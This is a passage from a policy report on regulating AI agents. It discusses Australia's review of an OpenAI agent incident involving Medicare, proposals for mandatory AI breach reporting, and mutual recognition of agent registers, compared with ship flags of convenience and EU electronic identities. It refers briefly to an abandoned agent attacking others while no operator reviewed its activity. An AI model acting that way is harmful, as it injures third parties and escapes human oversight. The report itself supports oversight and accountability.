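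The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the Australian prime minister's department (PM&C), called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose procedures suited malicious attacks but not an unfamiliar incident like this one. It recommended considering mandatory reporting with a deadline. In November, the government announced plans for a reporting duty and a regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government plans "significant penalties".

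If a 72-hour deadline had run from the day OpenAI recorded the breach, Australia would have been told by 15 August instead of 10 September, but OpenAI would still have taken weeks to notice the breach. An abandoned agent has no operator to review its activity, so a reporting duty would need to cover hosts and model providers that discover an agent has attacked someone else. Governments would also need a staffed contact point for these reports, since a prompt warning helps little if nobody reads it until the next day.

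### Recognising foreign registers

If every country built its own register of agents, an agent that worked in thirty countries might need thirty registrations. States could instead recognise one another's registers, so that a German host or Canadian bank would accept an agent registered in Brazil. This would save honest operators money and give victims abroad one place to ask for the responsible person's name. But businesses that refused unregistered agents would then have to rely on every register they had to accept, including the least carefully run.

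Shipping shows how enforcement across borders can fail. A ship has the nationality of the country that registers it, and that country must enforce safety rules on board. Many owners choose a "flag of convenience", a foreign register with low taxes, low fees or light regulation. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define the term. In the *M/V Saiga* case (1999), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that other states may not refuse to recognise a ship's nationality because this link is weak.

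The result can be a long chain of responsibility. The *Prestige*, an oil tanker that sank off Spain in 2002, flew the flag of the Bahamas, belonged to a Liberian company and had a Greek manager. Spain was still fighting the ship's insurer in court more than twenty years later.

Agents would make this problem worse. A small country could sell registrations online for $5 each without checking anyone's identity, and collect $5 million from a million agents while the harm fell on people elsewhere. An operator could also move an agent to a laxer register in minutes, whereas changing a ship's flag takes paperwork and fees.

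Some open registers, however, including those of Liberia and the Marshall Islands, have good safety records in European inspections. This is partly because a poor record would delay their customers' ships and cost them money. Since 1982, maritime authorities in Europe have coordinated inspections of foreign ships in port. They can detain a dangerous ship whatever its flag, and they inspect ships from registers with poor records more often. Discipline therefore comes largely from the ports, because shipowners need to do business there.

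Hosts, banks and large platforms are the closest thing agents have to ports. A state could recognise a foreign register only if the register verified a responsible person for each agent, required proof of insurance and answered urgent requests within a day. Inspectors could sample its entries and check whether the people named were real and could stop their agents. If too many failed these checks, businesses would have to make their own checks on agents from that register until it improved. Unlike shipping agreements, the agreement should say plainly that states may withdraw recognition.

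The European Union already does something similar for people's electronic identities. Member states review one another's schemes before approval, and must recognise approved schemes for access to public services. A state can be liable for damage if it negligently links an identity to the wrong person. The same liability would suit agent registers, because a country that had to pay for false entries would be less willing to sell them for $5. Liability would not help against unregistered agents, or against hosts in countries outside the agreement.
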